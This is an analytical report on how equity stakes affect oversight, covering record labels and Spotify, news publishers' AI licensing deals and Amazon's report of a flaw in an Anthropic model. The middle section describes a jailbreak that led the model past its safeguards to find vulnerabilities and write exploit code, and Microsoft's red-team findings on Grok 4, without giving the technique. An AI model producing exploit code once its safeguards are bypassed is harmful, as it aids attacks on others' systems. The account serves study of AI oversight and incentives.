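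By the end of June, Universal had completed just under a third of its planned sale of Spotify shares, for $467 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) estimated in August that this left Universal with about 2.6% of Spotify. If Universal completes the sale, it will keep about 1.5%.

The table compares the three labels' sales of Spotify shares. Universal has not said what percentage artists will receive, so the percentage shown for it is Music Business Worldwide's estimate, based on numbers in Pershing Square's bid.

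| Label | Spotify shares sold | Artists' part | Does the label ignore artists' debts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Half its stake, for $768 million in 2018 | More than $250 million, or about a third, including payments to labels it distributes | Yes |
| Warner | Its whole stake, for $504 million in 2018 | 25%, or about $126 million | No |
| Universal | $467 million worth in the first half of 2026 | About 28%, or $131 million | Yes |

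These payments do not show whether artists gained overall, because nobody outside the negotiations knows how much they would have earned in royalties if the labels had not taken the shares. An artist whose songs were popular in 2010 may also have waited more than 15 years for a payment from Universal.

### Deals with AI music companies

The major labels now face a similar choice with companies whose AI models generate songs. In 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued two of them, Suno and Udio, for copyright infringement. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music to it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call*, Udio would become a new platform in 2026, trained on licensed music, and artists could choose whether to take part.

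Universal also announced an alliance with Stability AI to develop tools for professional musicians, and a new licence with YouTube that includes "guardrails" around AI, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has a new YouTube deal that includes ‘guardrails’ around AI* reported.

Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said the new Udio platform would bring "further revenue opportunities for artists and songwriters and UMG". It is unclear from this statement whether Universal took any shares in Udio. If it did, Universal could gain from accepting a lower licence fee, as it could with Spotify.

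Giving artists a choice would offer them some protection, because those who thought the fee too low could keep their music off the platform. But they would need to know about any shares to judge whether the fee was fair. Sony told the UK committee in 2021 that it owned parts of other streaming services and would share the proceeds of stakes it got through licensing, but it did not mention AI companies.

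Owning shares in an AI music company could also weaken a label's scrutiny of it. Labels have a strong reason to look for AI models trained on their recordings without permission, and they can sue when they find one. But if a label owned part of the AI company, a lawsuit that damaged the company would also reduce the value of the label's shares.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

A record label's job is to get a good price, not to look for dangers. If it accepts too little from Spotify, its artists lose money, but it can repay them later by selling its shares and passing on the proceeds. An investor that keeps quiet about a dangerous AI model cannot undo the harm by sharing its profits afterwards.

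The argument that a 5% stake is too small to matter is also weaker for AI labs. A record label usually keeps most of any increase in royalties, so it has much more reason to bargain hard than to protect a small stake in Spotify. Amazon, by contrast, earns fees from selling Claude, which give it a reason beyond its stake not to publicize a danger.

Unlike the public, which has no contract with Amazon, the artists had contracts with their labels, and lawyers to enforce them, but they still could not make the labels account for the shares in court.

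A news publisher that took shares in an AI lab as payment for its articles would be selling its writers' work to a company it also investigates.

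## Would a publisher with shares in an AI lab still report on it critically?

AI labs pay news publishers mostly in cash, credits for AI tools or a share of revenue. No major lab is publicly known to have paid a news publisher in shares. The best evidence therefore comes from newspapers whose owners have a stake in a lab, and from newspapers with financial ties to other kinds of companies.

### How AI companies pay publishers

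By April 2026, rights holders of all kinds had signed about 280 content deals with AI companies, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). The best-known is OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, which is reportedly worth as much as $250 million in cash and credits over five years. Digiday puts the usual price of a content deal at $1 million to $5 million a year.

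Press Gazette, a trade publication that keeps a list of the deals, reports that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year and that Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million.

Other deals pay publishers by use. People Inc., a magazine publisher, has one of each kind. Its chief executive described the OpenAI deal as "all you can eat" and the Microsoft deal as "a la carte", Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* reports. ProRata, a start-up with an AI search engine, splits half of its revenue among publishers according to how often its answers draw on their content.

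OpenAI also funds journalism. According to CJR, under a three-year deal it is paying to start thirteen local newsletters at Axios, a news company that covers OpenAI.

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, comes closest to having taken shares in exchange for its articles. In November 2024 it licensed its content to the AI startup ProRata. OODA Loop's *Start-up ProRata.ai valued at $130mn after signing up UK publishers* reports that DMG acquired a stake "as part of the deal". UKTN's *Daily Mail owner acquires stake in generative AI startup* (2024) describes DMG as having invested in the company, so it may have paid for some or all of its shares.

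ProRata does not build the most capable models, and its business depends on paying publishers. DMG would probably profit if courts made every AI company pay publishers, so its stake in ProRata gives its newspapers a reason to be harder on OpenAI.

Disney made an agreement in December 2025 with OpenAI, a much larger lab. It would have let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters for three years. Disney would also have invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. Disney did not announce a cash fee for the licence, so the warrants may have been part of the payment.

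Disney also owns ABC News, which would have been covering a company its parent partly owned. But OpenAI shut Sora down, and the deal collapsed in March 2026. The companies had never finalised it, and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026).

### The Washington Post and other outlets with ties to a lab

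Amazon founder Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post and, through Amazon, has a stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If he holds about 8% of Amazon, his indirect interest in Anthropic was worth about $13 billion at the offer price, roughly 50 times the $250 million he paid for the Post in 2013. The Post also has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

Bezos does not seem to have interfered with the Washington Post's reporting on Amazon in his first years as owner. Marty Baron, then the paper's executive editor, said in 2017 that he had heard "not one word" from Bezos about critical coverage, which included a long article suggesting that Amazon could become a dangerous monopoly (Fortune, 2017). A former technology columnist at the Post recalls that Baron used to pass on readers' praise for columns critical of Amazon (*The truth about covering Amazon for Washington Post*, Talking Biz News). The columnist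 thought this independence was useful to the Post and possibly to Bezos.

The Post has since cut much of its technology coverage. Its managers did not explain the decision to the columnist, and there is no public evidence that Amazon's interests influenced it. But an owner can weaken scrutiny by employing fewer reporters, without interfering in any article.

The Washington Post's news reporters still routinely disclose Bezos's interests, but several of its editorials have not, according to OPB's *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure* (2025). Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editor of the editorial page, said that in her time "we never knowingly failed to disclose" such conflicts.

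Washingtonian (2026) found the same omission in pieces about data centres. In May, a retired Air Force officer argued in the Post that data centres were "foundational" to American military power. An editor's note described the officer's background but not the newspaper's links to Amazon. A guest column in March and a 50-minute podcast also omitted those links. The Post disclosed its partnership with OpenAI even less.

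Even a full disclosure of Bezos's ties to Amazon may not be enough in a story about Claude, because readers must also know that Amazon owns part of Anthropic to see the conflict. Time magazine has a similar indirect tie through its owner, Marc Benioff. He co-founded the software company Salesforce, whose venture arm joined a 2023 funding round for Anthropic.

The Associated Press discloses its tie to OpenAI at the end of its stories about the company, with a note that the two "have a licensing and technology agreement". CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) contrasts this with The City, a local news site in New York, which published an article based on ChatGPT's analysis without mentioning that it had received a grant from a programme OpenAI helped fund. The grant, of between $25,000 and $200,000, came through an intermediary, so The City's editors may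 not have thought of it as OpenAI's money.

### Suing one lab and licensing to another

A publisher can hold a lab to account through its journalism and through the courts. Owning shares in the lab could weaken that journalism, as the reporting model predicts, because a damaging story would lower their value. The shares could also discourage sources, since an employee who wanted to expose a danger at the lab might avoid a newspaper that owned part of it.

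Copyright lawsuits are a narrower check, but they can force a lab to reveal how it obtained its training data. The remedies can also be severe. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of every model trained on its content.

A licence usually ends the publisher's own claim against the lab, whether the lab pays in shares or in cash. Taipei Times (2024) argues in an opinion piece that the OpenAI deals are really settlements, since OpenAI had probably already copied the articles it was paying for. Louis Dreyfus, the chairman of Le Monde, said that without an agreement AI companies would use its content "without any benefit for us". The Decoder reports that Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, calls the payments essentially hush money and "pure lobbying" to prevent more lawsuits.

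Publishers with these deals have still sued other AI companies. The table gives five examples from Press Gazette's list, which runs to the end of May 2026.

| Publisher | Has a deal with | Is suing |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
| The New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |
| CNN | Meta | Perplexity |
| The Guardian | OpenAI, Google, ProRata | Cohere |
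| Folha (Brazil) | Google | OpenAI |

None of the five is suing a company it has a deal with. Payment may discourage publishers from suing, or publishers may simply sue the companies that refuse to pay. CNN, for instance, sued Perplexity after the two failed to agree on terms.

A publisher with shares in an AI lab would lose money if another newspaper won a lawsuit against the lab and the ruling lowered the lab's value. It might therefore decline to support the case, or stop lobbying for stricter copyright law. A publisher paid in cash would lose nothing from the ruling, and might even get a better price when its own licence expires.

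Suppose a publisher has $25 million of shares in a lab and could win $10 million by suing it. If a victory encouraged other claims and cut the lab's value by 10%, the publisher would lose $2.5 million on its shares, so it would still gain from suing. The loss would outweigh the damages only if the publisher held more than $100 million of shares. A small stake is unlikely to stop a publisher from pursuing a strong claim of its own, but it could easily stop the publisher from helping with somebody else's claim, since its shares could lose value and it would receive no damages.

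A stake could also make a publisher more eager to sue the lab's competitors. A publisher with shares in OpenAI might profit from a case that weakened Perplexity, whose search engine competes with ChatGPT, unless the ruling also applied to OpenAI.

### The Times of India's "private treaties"

Indian newspapers have accepted shares from companies they cover, though in return for advertising space rather than articles. Bennett, Coleman & Co. (BCCL), which publishes The Times of India, began the practice in 2005 with ten companies. By the end of 2007, its stakes in 140 companies were worth an estimated 15 billion rupees (about $380 million at the time).

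BCCL called the deals private treaties. It typically bought shares in a medium-sized company that wanted to become well known but could not afford much marketing. The company immediately paid the money back for guaranteed advertising, so little or no cash changed hands overall. afaqs! describes one client, ACE, that had never had an advertising budget before joining the scheme.

BCCL denied that its clients also received favourable news coverage. Its chief executive, Ravi Dhariwal, said in 2010 that clients signed a contract ruling this out and that "our editors don't even know" who the clients were. But BCCL listed its clients on a public website, where editors could have looked them up.

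One incident suggests that the stakes may have affected safety reporting. In May 2008, a lift crashed at a building site in Bengaluru, killing two workers and severely injuring seven. The Times of India did not name the developer, its private treaty client Sobha Developers, though other newspapers did. *Decoding BCCL III*, published on paranjoy.in, describes the case. Its author co-wrote a Press Council of India report on paid news. The stake may not have been the reason for the omission, because a newspaper can also leave out a name through caution or haste.

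India's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), feared that such deals would mislead investors. SEBI's *Mandatory disclosures by the media of its stake in corporate sector* (2010) describes three disclosure requirements that the Press Council adopted at SEBI's suggestion in February 2010. When a media company reported on a company it partly owned, it had to disclose its stake in the report. It also had to publish the size of its stakes on its website and reveal other ties, such as a seat on the company's board.

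BCCL did not fully comply with the first requirement. Dhariwal said that the company always disclosed a stake when the news was likely to move share prices, but that doing so in every article was unrealistic with 500 clients and an 11 pm deadline. He also argued that telling journalists about a stake would bias them.

A reporter who doesn't know about the publisher's stake in an AI lab cannot be influenced by it, but cannot disclose it either. Someone outside the newsroom could add the disclosure after the reporter finished the article, but this would work only once, because the reporter could learn of the stake by reading the published version.

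No study seems to measure how private treaties affected coverage. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary advertising. In *Analyzing Patterns and Influence of Advertising in Print Newspapers*, Vardhan, Kumaraguru and Garimella (2025) examined more than 12,000 editions of five Indian newspapers, including The Times of India. Companies that advertised more received more coverage, and it was more favourable. This may be partly because companies advertise more when they have good news to announce.

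### Studies of newspapers with financial ties

Car recalls make a better test, because readers want to know about dangerous cars and manufacturers would rather they didn't. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared car makers' advertising in US newspapers with the newspapers' coverage of safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition from other newspapers reduced this bias.

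The closest parallel to a newspaper that keeps quiet about a dangerous AI model involves newspapers that carried car makers' advertising. A car maker could withdraw its advertising after a hostile story, but a lab that had paid in shares could not take them back.

*Common Business Group Affiliation, Media Reporting, and Firm Real Effects* (Ru, Xie and Xue, 2022) comes closer to measuring the effect of ownership. It examines Chinese newspapers' articles about listed companies from 2005 to 2016. Some of the companies were linked to a newspaper because the same business group had invested in both, much as Bezos links the Post to Amazon. The linked newspapers' articles about these companies were about 14.8% more positive in tone than other newspapers' articles about them.

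The difference appeared only after the link formed, which makes it less likely that the newspapers had always preferred those companies. It was significant only where the group's holding in the company was relatively large. The groups could buy shares only in the part of the newspaper that handled printing and advertising, not the part that employed its editors, but this separation did not prevent the bias.

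Readers of connected newspapers also missed warnings of trouble. Companies were more likely to make a loss, force out their chief executive or incur a regulatory penalty in the year after unconnected newspapers wrote negatively about them. The tone of connected newspapers' coverage predicted none of these outcomes.

Censorship makes China an unusual setting, although its newspapers are freer to report on business than on politics. Outside China, according to Vardhan and colleagues, Gilens and Hertzman found that US newspapers whose owners had large television businesses gave more favourable coverage to a 1996 law that stood to benefit those businesses. But Ru and colleagues cite a study by DellaVigna and Hermle that found no bias in how News Corp's outlets reviewed its own films.

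Debt may influence coverage more than shares do. *Media Capture by Banks* (Durante, Fabiani and colleagues, 2025) studied how 20 newspapers in France, Germany, Spain and the UK covered the quarterly results of 30 banks between 2013 and 2018. In choosing which results to cover, newspapers favoured profits over losses by 19 percentage points more for their own lenders than for other banks. The bias was stronger at newspapers with heavy debts. Banks that owned shares in a newspaper did not seem to get better coverage, but such cases were rare, and the ownership ran in the opposite direction from a publisher holding shares in an AI lab.

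No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to compare how outlets with and without AI deals cover AI companies. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release, but doesn't separate outlets with deals from those without. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) examines ChatGPT's citations rather than news coverage. It found that ChatGPT cited pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal 48% more than pages from publishers without one. According to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI usually signs the largest publisher in a country, so publisher size may explain some of that difference.

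Researchers could adapt the Chinese study's method. The publishers signed with OpenAI at different times, so they could test whether each publisher's coverage of OpenAI became more favorable after its deal, relative to its coverage of labs that were not paying it.

The evidence so far is anecdotal, though some of it is encouraging. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* describes how writers at The Atlantic and Vox Media criticised their employers' deals with OpenAI in their own publications when the deals were signed in May 2024. But criticising an employer's deal is easier than spending months investigating the company paying the employer, and outsiders can't tell how many such investigations a newsroom never started.

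### Shares or cash?

The best argument for taking shares is that publishers helped create the labs' value, and a fixed fee doesn't rise with it. A publisher that gets $5 million a year for five years receives $25 million however successful the lab becomes. If it took $25 million in shares instead and the lab's value rose fivefold, it would have $125 million.

Shares can also lose value. BCCL's stakes did after the stock market dropped in 2008, but it still had to provide the advertising it had promised at the old prices. A publisher that has licensed its archive for shares would face the same risk, and few newspapers can afford to wait years for money they may never receive.

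The second argument for owning shares, that they give publishers a say in how the lab behaves, is unlikely to hold at this scale. In OpenAI's 2026 funding round, $25 million would have bought about 0.003% of the company, and even Amazon has no vote at Anthropic. Publishers would probably get more influence by writing conditions into their licences, such as a requirement to link to their articles.

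The main argument for cash rather than shares is that it leaves the publisher freer to criticise the lab. This is clearly true of money the lab has already paid, but less clear when the publisher hopes to renew the deal. Suppose a damaging story would cut the lab's value by 5%. A publisher with $25 million of shares would lose $1.25 million. A publisher paid in cash would lose an expected $2.5 million if the story raised the risk of losing another $25 million deal by ten percentage points, so cash would discourage the story more than shares would.

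The comparison reverses if the shares rise in value to $125 million, because the same story would then cost the publisher $6.25 million. A lab could also pay in both shares and annual fees, which would give the publisher both reasons to avoid critical coverage.

Payment by use or by share of revenue falls between shares and a fixed fee. The publisher owns no part of the lab, but its income drops if a story drives away the lab's customers. A fixed fee paid in advance, with no promise of renewal, would discourage critical reporting least. A publisher paid in shares could be nearly as free to criticize the lab if it sold them immediately, but it would give up the growth that made them attractive.

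## Why did Amazon report a flaw in a model made by a company it part-owned?

The reporting model predicts that an investor who finds a flaw will usually prefer to tell the lab rather than anyone else. In June 2026, Amazon researchers told Anthropic that they had got past the safeguards of a new Claude model, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury secretary two days after the model's release. The government forced the model offline the next day. Amazon has not publicly explained why it told officials, and published accounts disagree about how the warning came about.

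### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US and UK governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

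Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the most detailed account of the episode, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat AI-powered attacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

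The government contacted Anthropic on 12 June. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

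The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

### How serious was the flaw?

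Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It repeated Amazon's tests on less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and those models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

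Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none was more capable than Mythos. Anthropic measured what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, but officials may therefore have worried about what a more determined attacker could obtain from the powerful model behind the safeguards. The tests on weaker models address the researchers' results but not that worry. In response to it, Anthropic could point out that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

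### How the warning reached the government

If Jassy only made a passing remark, there should be no sign that Amazon planned to approach the government. Herrera and Nolan's account fits this best. They report that the subject came up by chance on a call that was already scheduled. But their sources for this were two people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to play down the company's initiative because Anthropic is one of its largest customers.

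In Axios's account, Amazon acted more deliberately, calling officials on the night of Thursday, 11 June, to share a report on the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a third version, from Politico's source, in which officials first asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. It is unclear whether they had also asked for the tests.

These accounts could all be partly true. Officials might have asked a general question, Jassy might have mentioned the jailbreak in reply, and Amazon might have sent the details that night. But even in the version most favourable to Amazon, only the first remark was unplanned. Jassy then chose to speak to Bessent. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* that the Wall Street Journal also reported this conversation.

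It is harder to establish whether Jassy wanted the government to act. Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether he expected export controls, though they think he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs, which makes it less likely that he was asking for action against just one of them. An Amazon spokesperson said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details, which leaves the question open.

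Officials may have needed little persuading. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company.

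David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed Anthropic, saying that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly. Amazon's warning set off the events of 12 June, but Jassy could not have known how either side would respond.

### Amazon's possible motives

The simplest explanation is that Amazon thought the flaw was dangerous. A company that believed this would tell the lab first, describe the wider problem honestly and want a quick fix. Amazon did tell Anthropic promptly, and Jassy's comments about other labs' models also fit this explanation.

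Concern about security explains less well why Amazon went to the government so quickly. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. Anthropic had at most two days to do so, and none of the published accounts describes how it answered Amazon in that time. Going to the government was a natural next step if Anthropic dismissed the finding, but security is a weaker explanation if Anthropic was already working on a fix.

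Amazon also had a business to protect. Companies and public bodies run software on its cloud, and a model that helped attackers could endanger those customers no matter where the attackers had bought access to it. Amazon would then have wanted Anthropic to fix Fable 5 for everyone, and might have thought the government could speed that up. It could have acted the same way out of concern for the public, and the record is not enough to tell the two motives apart. Either could outweigh any incentive its stake gave it to stay silent.

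Fear of being sued was probably not Amazon's main reason for reporting the flaw. A company with that worry would probably have stopped selling the model first. Amazon's cloud had been offering Fable 5, since Anthropic later promised to "re-enable" access there, and no published account describes Amazon withdrawing it before the government's order. Amazon did put its findings in writing, as a company worried about liability would, but security researchers normally do that too.

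Amazon may have wanted to stay on good terms with the administration, which was already hostile to Anthropic after a dispute over military use of Claude. If so, we would expect Amazon to answer officials' questions readily and perhaps volunteer information, which is consistent with both Politico's account and Amazon's own statement. Amazon also had reason to fear officials later learning that it had known about a flaw and said nothing. But there is no public evidence that Jassy offered the information in return for a favour.

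Some analysts suspected that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases" because the two companies sell rival models. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group, a research firm, argued that Amazon was losing the race to build the best models, so it would not suffer much if the leader had a setback.

Amazon's investments make this explanation doubtful. The company did not disclose the size of its stake in Anthropic at the time, but Fortune reported on 4 June that outside estimates were in the mid-to-high teens of percent. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, so a 15% stake would have been worth about $145 billion. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and Roytburg attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit that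 quarter to Anthropic.

Amazon's stake in OpenAI was much smaller, at roughly 5%. For every $100 of value that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would have lost $15 on one stake and gained $5 on the other. To break even, Amazon's own models would have had to capture more than a tenth of Anthropic's loss, even if OpenAI had captured all the rest. That is unlikely if Amazon's models are as far behind as Hinchcliffe believes. Many customers could also have switched to older Claude models, which stayed online.

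Competition is the least supported of the proposed explanations. A competitor would have had reason to single out Anthropic and to lobby for the controls to continue, but Jassy included other labs in the warning, and Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon stepped back from the negotiations afterwards. The evidence better fits the explanation that Amazon took the finding seriously, was used to discussing security with officials and did not expect them to react so strongly.

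### Did Amazon act against its own interest as a shareholder?

The answer depends largely on what Jassy expected the government to do. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an accident would have cut Anthropic's value by 40%. If Jassy expected a shutdown that would cut it by 5%, reporting would have lowered the value of Amazon's stake by about $7.2 billion, and would have been better for the stake than silence only if the chance of an accident was above 12.5%. If he expected officials only to press Anthropic for a fix, cutting its value by 0.5%, the loss would have been about $0.7 billion and the threshold 1.25%.

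In the first case, Amazon's decision would be strong evidence that a large investor can put other considerations ahead of the value of its shares. In the second, Amazon may have expected the report to cost it little, so the episode would be weak evidence of how investors behave when they know a warning will cost them a lot.

The stake may also have mattered less if Jassy knew that other companies were about to complain, because keeping quiet would then have done little to protect Amazon's investment. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Reuters' source described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week (The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026)). The reports do not name the other companies or say whether they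 owned shares in Anthropic.

The episode refutes the strongest form of the worry about equity stakes, that a part-owner will never look for or report flaws. Amazon owned roughly 15% of the lab, and its resale fees and cloud contract were also at risk. It still looked for flaws in the lab's newest model, found one, and reported it both privately and to outsiders within days of the release.

But nobody can observe what Amazon would have done without its shares. It might have gone to the government a day earlier, published its findings, or chosen to stop selling Fable 5. One report is also not enough to tell how often investors stay silent. Amazon may have found other flaws in Claude that it never reported to officials.

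Investors may also behave differently after seeing what happened to Fable 5. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government. It could also discourage their shareholders, who now know that one conversation can help take a lab's best product off the market within about a day. Amazon engineers joked that their company had "snitched", one of them told Herrera and Nolan. The damage to Anthropic does not seem to have lasted, however. It went public in November at a valuation well above June's $965 billion.

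Anthropic responded by starting work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things.

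If officials used such a scale, a minor flaw would be less likely to lead to a shutdown, and an investor would lose less by reporting one. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have a financial interest in Anthropic, so they have a reason to prefer a scale that rates few flaws in its models as severe.

### Microsoft's tests of Grok 4

Microsoft's handling of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, gives some idea of how a cloud company treats a lab it does not own part of. Microsoft had no publicly reported stake in xAI at the time, but a small holding is possible because xAI was private and did not have to name its shareholders.

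Microsoft had a business interest in selling Grok. In May 2025, it added two versions of the model to its cloud, running them on its own machines and billing customers for their use (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval*). It was more careful with a later version, Grok 4. The Verge reported that Microsoft's red team, the staff who try to make a model misbehave, had "ugly" findings. Microsoft therefore let only selected customers try Grok 4 at first (Çıtak, 2025, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*).

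After about a month of safety tests and work with xAI, Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale with its own content filter switched on by default. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4* (2025), describes it as "less aligned" than others that Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. Microsoft warns there of a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests, and advises customers to run their own tests before using the model in a product.

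Microsoft did more than Amazon in some respects. It delayed general sale of the model, added a safeguard and told every potential customer what it had found. Amazon seems to have tested Fable 5 only after release, and it has not published its findings. But Microsoft decided to sell a model that it considered less safe than the alternatives, and there is no report that it took its concerns to the government.

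Microsoft's openness may have had causes other than its lack of a stake. Grok's erratic behaviour was already well known, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* notes, so a critical assessment contained little that would surprise customers. The dangers also differed, because a warning about explicit or offensive content helps a customer choose a filter, while publishing the details of a working jailbreak could help attackers.

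Microsoft was not neutral either. It was OpenAI's main partner and sold OpenAI's models in the same catalogue as Grok, so it could profit if customers chose those instead. It has not always been so cautious with labs in which it has no known stake. Çıtak recounts that earlier in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing and release of R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

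A fairer comparison would use reports from a single host. Microsoft now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it publishes safety notes on models from many labs. Researchers could compare those notes with test results from an evaluator that has no stake in any of the labs, and check whether Microsoft describes models from the labs it partly owns more favorably.

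## When have investors pressed a lab over its safety decisions, and in which direction?

Investors in AI labs have pressed hardest when they stood to lose money quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors pushed its board to reinstate the chief executive it had just dismissed. In March 2026, some of Anthropic's investors wanted it to calm a dispute with the Pentagon. The clearest public call for more caution came from a New York pension official whose funds owned almost none of Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares five weeks after that call.

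### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board of directors before November 2023, but the two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In principle, Microsoft could have used the safety board to slow a launch that OpenAI wanted.

In the best-known lapse, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Roose (2024) reported the claim in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft denied it at first and confirmed it after publication. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board later heard that Bing was behaving strangely towards users but did nothing to stop a wider launch.

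In *The Optimist*, a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Hagey (2025) writes that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

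There is no public sign that Microsoft pressed OpenAI to allow the test in India. Microsoft had little need to, because it already had access to the model and ran Bing itself. Once a lab has given an investor its model, the lab can't enforce a safety review by withholding the model until the review ends.

### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit, and no investor could vote its members out. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no say in the decision.

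Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that by 18 November, investors and employees were pressing the board to take Altman back. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research lab. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs, unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Altman was back by 22 November, and only one of the directors who had removed him kept a seat.

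Microsoft's job offer put pressure on the board because it made the employees' threat to resign believable. People who resign in protest normally lose their salaries and may not find comparable work. With guaranteed jobs at Microsoft, these employees would give up little by leaving and could keep working with the same colleagues. The board could still refuse to reinstate Altman, but it might then have lost almost all of the company's employees.

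Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

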